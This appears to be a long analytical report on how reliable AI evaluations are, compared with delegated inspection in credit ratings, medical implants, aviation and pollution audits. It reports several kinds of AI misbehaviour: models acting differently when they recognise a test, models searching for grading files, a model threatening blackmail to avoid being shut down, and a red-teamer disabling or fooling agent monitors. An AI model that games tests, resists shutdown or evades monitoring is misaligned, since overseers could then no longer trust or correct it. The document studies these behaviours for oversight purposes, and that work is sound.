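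Models may recognise tests more often than they mention it. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings and found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and 16% of the tasks in a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. They class the effect on the programming scores as undetermined because nobody had measured the models' behaviour on matching real tasks.

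Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide better evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. The model's covert behaviour in tests had fallen after OpenAI trained it not to scheme, but the training had also made it more aware of its situation, which may explain some of the improvement. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of test awareness of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models, some of which searched for the file that would grade their work. These figures come from different models, so they don't reliably show how fast test awareness is growing.

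Anthropic's August risk report listed as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. To treat a low rate of misbehaviour as evidence of safety, a reader therefore needs to know whether the evaluator compared the test with ordinary use.

### Faults in the test itself

SWE-bench Verified also had more ordinary faults. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real programming problems that software developers had checked. AI developers reported their models' scores, which customers and journalists used to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

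The correction took 18 months and came from the organisation that had vouched for the test, which should have helped it reach people who used the test. But readers could not work out from OpenAI's announcement what the old scores should have been, because rejecting correct solutions lowers scores and memorisation raises them. If the automatic checks reject one correct solution in ten, a model that can solve 70% of the problems will score 63%. A model that can solve 60% and has memorised the solutions to another 10% will get the same score. A customer comparing the two scores could not tell that the first model was better.

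Experts who write an answer key can also know less than the model they are testing. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained errors. The final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers corrected the marks before publication, so readers never relied on the faulty ones.

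This problem will become more common as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 6% of questions and a model on 2%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the key is wrong about three times in four, so if evaluators automatically trust the key, most of the answers they mark wrong will be correct. But if they re-examine only those answers, their corrections can only raise the score. They should also re-examine some of the answers marked right, because the key and the model may have made the same mistake.

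In December 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed a fault in one of its own tests, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the simulation had no security team watching for intruders.

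The head start makes the result weaker evidence that the model could break into a similar network from scratch. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error matters much less for the conclusion that the newer models are better hackers. Repeating the runs without the head start would show how much it helped. The institute disclosed the error when it published the result, so readers of the full account did not have to wait for a correction.

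### A missing answer counted as a no

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none thought so.

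METR found that this was not quite true. Five people had originally given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to discuss their views. Four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted this person as a no. METR learned about the missing answer by corresponding with Anthropic, so someone who read only the report could not have discovered it.

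The survey's design was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest chance staff could choose was "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as ruling it out. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the results. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressured these people strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations, so it was deferring to Anthropic on this point.

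METR started its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March and published on 8 May. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, so it wrote two reviews, one of the original report and one of the expected revision. METR (2026) recommended reading the review of the original, which describes the error. A reader who saw only the corrected report might never learn of the error.

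METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible reports of the model automating research. Those who had accepted Anthropic's conclusion were therefore probably right about the risk but wrong about how well the survey supported it.

Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model also changed during a review. METR received one version dated 11 February and another on 3 March, and published reviews of both (METR, 2026).

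### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, programs that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on the 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 report, about four months after the gap ended.

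Readers of Anthropic's earlier risk ratings had trusted the company's account of its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how the company retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was no higher than "low". Many readers may have missed the correction, since most news coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The Next Web, however, considered a gap in the company's filters more serious.

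Evaluators could have tested the classifiers, found that they worked well, and still missed this error, because such a test measures only what a classifier blocks when it is running. Someone has to examine records of the developer's traffic to find out whether the classifier is running everywhere it should be.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report expressed more uncertainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative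 than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from other causes such as more computing power. Anthropic's public statement therefore left readers more confident than the company was that it remained below the threshold.

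Journalists and analysts relied on the public version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated on the day of publication that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report mildly reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it, but even a careful reader had no way to check this.

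METR could check Anthropic's assessment because Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive internal data. On 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This corrected the public record, but people who had read only the August coverage may never have heard about the correction.

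METR published a separate estimate for October on the same day as its review. Most of its team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Rates of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores put the rate at about 1.9 times the earlier pace. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR therefore has better evidence that progress accelerated than that it exactly doubled.

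According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for this estimate, so readers could not examine it. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk that METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

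METR described the evidence it had to leave out and warned readers that they were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers had to take less on trust in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered four developers. METR said the redactions in that report hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR's judgement is good evidence, but its staff can be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. They changed their minds after seeing detailed data, which makes their new view more credible by Bennington's standard. But outsiders still cannot repeat the analysis to look for mistakes.

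### Right results stretched too far

A score can be accurate and still not support the claim that people attach to it. GPQA is a test of 448 graduate-level science questions, which experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, examined three claims that people might base on a high score:

- The model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The test mostly supports this.
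- The model can answer specialised questions across the sciences. This needs more evidence, such as open-ended questions and tests in medicine and engineering.
- The model has general graduate-level reasoning ability. The test largely fails to support this, because it does not cover reasoning outside those three sciences.

The third claim can be corrected without withdrawing a GPQA score, but only if someone notices that the claim has become broader than the test. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmark performance to help classify the risk of AI models, so a lawmaker who overestimates what a test covers could treat an unsafe model as safe or restrict a safe one unnecessarily.

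News coverage can overstate a result in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Headlines reported that the system resorted to blackmail when told it would be removed, and the result came up in Congress. Most of the coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce this behaviour. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that they closed off the model's alternatives one by one, for example by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and could not be reached. The model could still have accepted being replaced.

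The experiment shows that the model could blackmail someone in these circumstances, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues draw the same distinction. If a model recognised that it was being tested, a claim that it can do something still holds, but a claim about how often it does so becomes weaker. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, said the team had always made clear that this was a stress test. If so, the evaluators described their result correctly, and the error arose later, when others passed the result on.

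Critics of evaluations can overreach too. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed the UK institute's report on scheming tests showed that AI evaluations rest on "a flawed methodology". The institute's researchers had criticised many scheming tests but explicitly exempted some. Officials who accepted Sacks's version would have distrusted sound tests along with weak ones.

Coverage of other results dropped their qualifications within days. AP (2026) summarised METR's November finding as showing that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. The day after the UK institute published its hacking results, Constantin (2026) covered them under the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which gave the time of the quickest of 12 runs. The summary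 beneath the headline mentioned that the safeguards were off but not that the model had a head start. Readers who stopped there would have missed a correction that the institute had published with the result.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Even a faultless test just before release reveals little about what happened earlier. In 2026, AI agents were responsible for a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final model could not have caught it. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but such an investigation can only help prevent future incidents.

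A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outsiders who test only public models therefore miss a growing part of what developers' AI systems do. They can also misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. A lasting acceleration looks much more likely when the unreleased models are included.

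Apollo Research wants outsiders to review how developers train their models, as well as the finished product. An evaluator that worked with several developers could build expertise in detecting scheming that no single developer has a commercial reason to acquire. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider could learn, and it thinks the arrangement will work only if many developers take part. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such work, but its interest does not affect the logic of its argument, because a model can cause harm before anyone tests the final version.

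The AI Security Institute has suggested testing a model at several points. Evaluators could test when a model in training outperforms the previous best model, and again after release if the developer adds a tool such as web search or if outside researchers find new ways to draw out its abilities. Each of these changes can make an earlier result out of date, even if it was correct at the time.

Outsiders also need to test the systems meant to catch a model's misbehaviour. METR (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The result does not mean that a current model could do the same. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.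 The test still revealed weaknesses that nobody could have found by testing the finished model alone.

### Errors that nobody has found

These cases cannot show how often AI evaluations are wrong. Twelve disclosed errors would be a known error rate of 12% across 100 evaluations, but only 0.12% across 10,000. Nobody has a complete count of evaluations, many of which developers never publish. Sound evaluations also attract little attention, because a reviewer who confirms a result has less to write about than one who overturns it.

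Evaluators could estimate how many errors remain undiscovered by adapting a method ecologists use for unseen animals. Suppose two reviewers examine the same report separately. One finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer's eight errors are also 40% of all the errors in the report, there are 20 in total. The two lists contain 14 different errors, so about six remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding an error are unrelated. If both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the real number is higher.

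Some errors would be hard for any reviewer to detect. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access to the model (METR, 2026). If Anthropic had miscalculated one of the 212 scores, METR might well have repeated the mistake without knowing. There is no sign that this happened, but such an error would probably go unnoticed.

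The known errors are also a poor guide to which developers are most reliable. Anthropic appears in many of these cases, partly because it publishes long reports and lets METR compare some of them with internal data. A developer that published only one page of scores would give reviewers much less to correct, so ranking developers by their number of known errors would favor those that disclosed the least.

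## Delegated inspection in other industries

Regulators in finance, medicine and aviation relied on other people's inspections long before anyone tested an AI model. Some of these arrangements failed so badly that official inquiries and courts established who had checked what. These cases were investigated because they ended in disaster, so they can show how delegated inspection fails but not how often it does.

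### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating predicts how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into mortgage-backed securities, which entitled investors to a share of the borrowers' repayments. Most investors could not examine the loans in each bundle, so they relied on ratings, the highest of which was AAA. Even pension funds, cities, insurers and university endowments relied on them, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

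The law encouraged investors to rely on credit ratings. In 2011, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that some banks, insurers and pension funds had to hold assets with high ratings. A high rating made a security eligible for these buyers even if the rating was wrong. Financial regulation therefore depended on the rating agencies' models, but another law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the agencies, from examining the substance or methods of those models.

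The agencies ran banks' data about the loans through these models without checking it against borrowers' files. The models also had faults that accurate data would not have fixed. They drew on little experience of high-risk loans, or of what borrowers do when house prices stagnate or fall, and they relied on wrong assumptions about correlation, the tendency of loans to fail together.

Correlation mattered even more once banks began to reuse the riskier parts of old securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, bankers repackaged the low-rated parts, which had become hard to sell, into new securities called collateralized debt obligations. The agencies gave most of these new securities AAA ratings.

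Suppose a new security combines ten old ones, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its best-protected investors lose money only if at least five fail. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of this is about 1 in 600. If the ten fail only together, because they all depend on the same house prices, the chance is 1 in 10. Ten evaluators with the same blind spot likewise provide much less protection than their number suggests.

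Analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest credit rating agencies, knew that mortgage risks were growing. But the companies that issued mortgage-backed securities paid for the ratings, and accurate ratings would have discouraged investors and reduced the agencies' profits. Investors could not easily turn to a rival, since by some accounts three agencies issued about 98% of all ratings.

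In July 2007 the two agencies began downgrading these securities in large numbers, and they eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on them to junk. Investors who had spread their money across many AAA securities found that the securities all depended on house prices.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. It did little to change who pays for ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank the rating agencies by accuracy, which would have given investors the kind of track record that Goldman thought might be the best evidence about an expert.

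### Implants that the inspector did not have to examine

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed the approval of a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Surgeons and patients could not analyse the silicone themselves, so they relied on TÜV's certificate.

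In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany two years earlier, had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the substitution if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

TÜV's job was to audit PIP's quality system, the procedures that were supposed to control the company's production. An auditor can confirm that a factory has a sound procedure for approving silicone without learning what goes into the implants. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), notified bodies such as TÜV had no general legal obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records.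 They had to take further steps only if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, and an inspector who examines neither the devices nor the business records is unlikely to find such evidence.

The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients. It left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). A French court had already found TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, but the German courts that had ruled on such claims had rejected them, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

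Mezher (2017) reported in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. A fraud could still last for years between visits, but a manufacturer can no longer count on having time to hide it.

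### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new American aircraft are safe to fly. It has long delegated some of this work to people in the industry, and in 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority to do it. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives checked designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf. Airlines and passengers who relied on the FAA were therefore relying partly on Boeing's own employees.

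Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. The pilots counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another faulty sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157.

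Some of Boeing's representatives had known about the dangers. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the main account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA. In 2013, a representative had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training.

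One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the test result to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight in 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA certified the aircraft without fully understanding Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS and did not fully understand them until after the first crash. It also found that the process did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

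More government inspectors would not have solved every problem. The House committee described several cases in which the FAA's own experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe, and FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report safety problems.

A missing detail in a report also contributed to the first crash. The day before, another crew had the same problem with the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit realized they could stop it by cutting power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not this solution, so the next crew took off without knowing about it.

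The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada. Congress passed a reform law in 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reported that the inspector general still thought much work remained. The inspector general's website lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, one of which is to update the rules on adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

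The same watchdog described the FAA's historical safety record as excellent. Boeing's representatives had helped approve many aircraft that flew safely for years, and we cannot learn from an inquiry into two crashes whether the FAA would have done better without the representatives.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Researchers need to check many inspections to learn how often inspectors misreport and whether better incentives would stop them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

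From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the average fee was well below the cost of taking the measurements. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

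The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system. The other 240 kept the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool of money |
| Fee for a year's audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year |
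| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Random assignment prevented plants from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one. Auditors were paid from a central pool, so their fees did not depend on pleasing the plant, and the fees were high enough to cover the work. For the repeat measurements, known as back-checks, engineers from independent colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The researchers could then compare the two sets of results. If each audit visit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits has an 11% chance that none of them is back-checked.

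Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also back-checked plants in the usual system, whose auditors did not expect it. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

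Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer will sometimes get different results. But differences caused by this variation should go in both directions, and the auditors' readings should not cluster just below the limit.

The reformed system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

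Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The reduction came from the most polluting plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator applied penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants, or had their power cut off, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of penalties.

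The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the usual system. The researchers had good reasons to think these were genuine, but capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Water pollution clearly fell, but there was no statistically significant change in air pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which could suggest that both clearly fell.

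We can't tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system received the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts probably work only in combination. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still invent the readings. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other parts, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When it started, reported pollution in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. But the researchers did not randomise who received the bonus, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

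This uncertainty became important in 2015, when Gujarat adopted the reform's random assignment and fixed fees. Four years later, officials still reviewed the auditors' reports themselves and sent nobody to repeat the measurements, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Nobody knows how much of the 80% improvement survives without back-checks. India's 2025 national rules also assign environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

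### What the failures have in common

In all four cases, the inspectors' income depended on the company whose product they were judging. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor.

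Money doesn't explain every failure, though. An agency paid by investors could also have misjudged how many mortgages would default together. At least one of Boeing's representatives raised the right concerns, but only with Boeing.

The inspectors also examined descriptions of the product more closely than the product itself. TÜV audited PIP's procedures, the rating agencies analysed banks' data about loans, and the FAA relied on safety assessments that Boeing had prepared. Requiring direct inspection is not enough either. Auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure pollution at the plant, but the low fees and suspicious readings suggest that some reported figures without taking all the measurements.

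Once a certificate existed, the rules gave people little reason to ask further questions. A high rating made a security eligible for cautious investors to buy, and notified bodies had no general duty to investigate further unless something seemed wrong. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, distrusted the audits so much that it hardly used them, and even an honest auditor's warning might therefore have had no effect.

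The failures would have needed different remedies. An unannounced visit might have exposed PIP's silicone, but it would not have revealed the mistake in the mortgage models, which was about what would happen if house prices fell. A duty to disclose test results could have helped the FAA, but a company willing to conceal its materials, as PIP was, might have ignored it.

### How AI evaluation compares

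AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. Paying evaluators from a central pool would remove only part of their dependence on developers, who would still control their access. A developer's own safety staff are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives, but they lack the representatives' formal duty to the regulator.

AI evaluation also lacks the settled standards that made the Gujarat experiment possible. Back-checks can expose a false report only if people have agreed beforehand on what to measure and how. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and auditors and engineers measured them in the same way. If an auditor reported 140 and an engineer soon afterwards found 400, there was reason to suspect the auditor's report. Two honest AI evaluators can differ by more than that. METR's estimate of the task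 length that GPT-5.6 Sol could manage varied more than twentyfold, depending on how it counted cheating.

When evaluators agree on a method, AI models should be easier to back-check than factories, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a second evaluator can run the same questions on an identical copy of the model. A back-checker could remotely repeat a random fifth of a developer's tests if the developer allowed access to the right version.

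Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. The engineers avoided this by arriving unannounced. AI models that recognise tests create a similar problem. An evaluator can keep its timing secret from the developer, but the model may still recognise the test from the questions.

Aviation investigators can learn from decades of crashes, and rating agencies can compare their predictions with actual defaults. AI evaluators have almost no such record for catastrophic risks. Even a long record can mislead people if conditions change, as the rating agencies discovered when house prices fell.

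AI evaluation does not yet have a certificate as influential as an AAA rating or an FAA approval. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could become that influential if customers and officials treat them as proof of safety, regardless of what the auditors examined.

Accurate reports also need consequences to change behaviour. In Gujarat, only the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, reduced their pollution. A developer that received an unfavourable report under the White House accord on AI safety might lose customers, but nobody could use the accord to stop it from releasing the model.

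## How an oversight pipeline can limit cascading deference

In the virus example, the hospital group's confidence rested partly on a training experiment that only the developer's engineers had seen. Better record-keeping would have revealed this, and a second test of the right claim might have caught the mistake. Researchers have tested parts of the measures below on students, AI agents or factories, but most of the measures are still proposals for AI oversight.

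### Marking each claim

A safety conclusion usually combines several claims, some much better supported than others. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Each claim should come with its assumptions and limits.

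Readers also need to know who has tested each claim. An evaluator could mark a claim as "checked" if someone tested it in a way that could have shown it was wrong, "reported" if the evaluator took it from another party's work, and "asserted" if nobody has offered evidence for it. The virus evaluation would then look like this:

| Claim | Mark | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores 30% on the evaluator's 40 questions | Checked | Evaluator |
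| The model scores 34% on the developer's 200 questions | Reported | Developer |
| Further training on virology makes little difference | Reported | Developer |
| The questions are a good substitute for laboratory work | Asserted | Developer |
| A model that answers fewer than half of them gives no serious help | Asserted | Developer |

The evaluator's published summary hid the fact that it had checked only one claim in five.

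Officials can also use marks to decide which claims to check next. Suppose an official thinks four of these claims are each 98% likely to be true but gives the one about further training only 60%. If the conclusion needs all five, and their errors are unrelated, it is about 55% likely to hold. More work on the four stronger claims could not raise that figure above 60%.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) splits a real safety conclusion in this way. Apollo argues that developers can safely continue only if they can say that training did not reward the model for subverting them, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that they would detect the model reasoning about it. A developer that can't detect such reasoning may also miss attempts at subversion, so the third claim depends on the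 fourth. An evaluator should therefore record which claims depend on each other as well as who checked them.

Regulators could make developers do some of this work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed in *Declare and Justify* that developers be required to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have considered every serious threat and drawn out the model's full abilities. They thought many of these assumptions could not yet be justified well, and that development should stop in such cases. OpenAI has made the milder recommendation that evaluation reports specify which claim a test was meant to support.

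The experiment by Xie and colleagues on teams of AI agents is the closest thing to a test of claim marking. Software that identified suspicious claims but could not block them hardly reduced the spread of errors. People may respond to marks better than those agents did, but a developer would be unwise to count on it. Its release committee could adopt a rule against releasing a model while a claim that could reverse the decision is still only asserted.

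### Counting sources by origin

A reader can trace each reported claim back to someone who made an observation, or to a document that gives no source. The hospital group's file contains the developer's report, the evaluator's summary, the official's approval and the newspaper article. All four support the claim about further training, but they rely on a single experiment. The claim that the model does badly on virology questions has two origins, because the evaluator ran its own test, while the claim about the 50% line has none.

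Greenberg used the same method on published research, as did Puy and colleagues, but only after the claims had spread widely. Puy and colleagues had to work through thousands of documents. An evaluator that recorded its sources while writing would have far less work to do. It could also put the count on the front page, since most readers in the experiments on shared sources did not correct for the overlap until someone pointed it out.

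The record of each test should include the question set, the grader and the version of the model, as well as who ran it. If two evaluators write separate questions but use the same model judge, their grades come from a single source, which the evaluators' names alone would not show. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, proposes common principles for reporting evaluations because developers, agencies and outside researchers have different interests and disclose different things.

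Confidentiality can stop readers from tracing a claim back to its original evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where it relied on hidden evidence.

### Recording a second judgement before seeing the first

An evaluator who knows an earlier verdict may follow it, and in the cascade model a long line of such followers is hardly better than one evaluator. A pipeline could avoid this with a simple procedure:

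1. Two evaluators receive the same claim and the same access to the model, but not each other's results.
2. Each sends a dated verdict, with reasons and a level of confidence, to someone with no stake in the outcome.
3. They exchange evidence and arguments, and either may change its mind.
4. The final report gives both the original and the revised verdicts.

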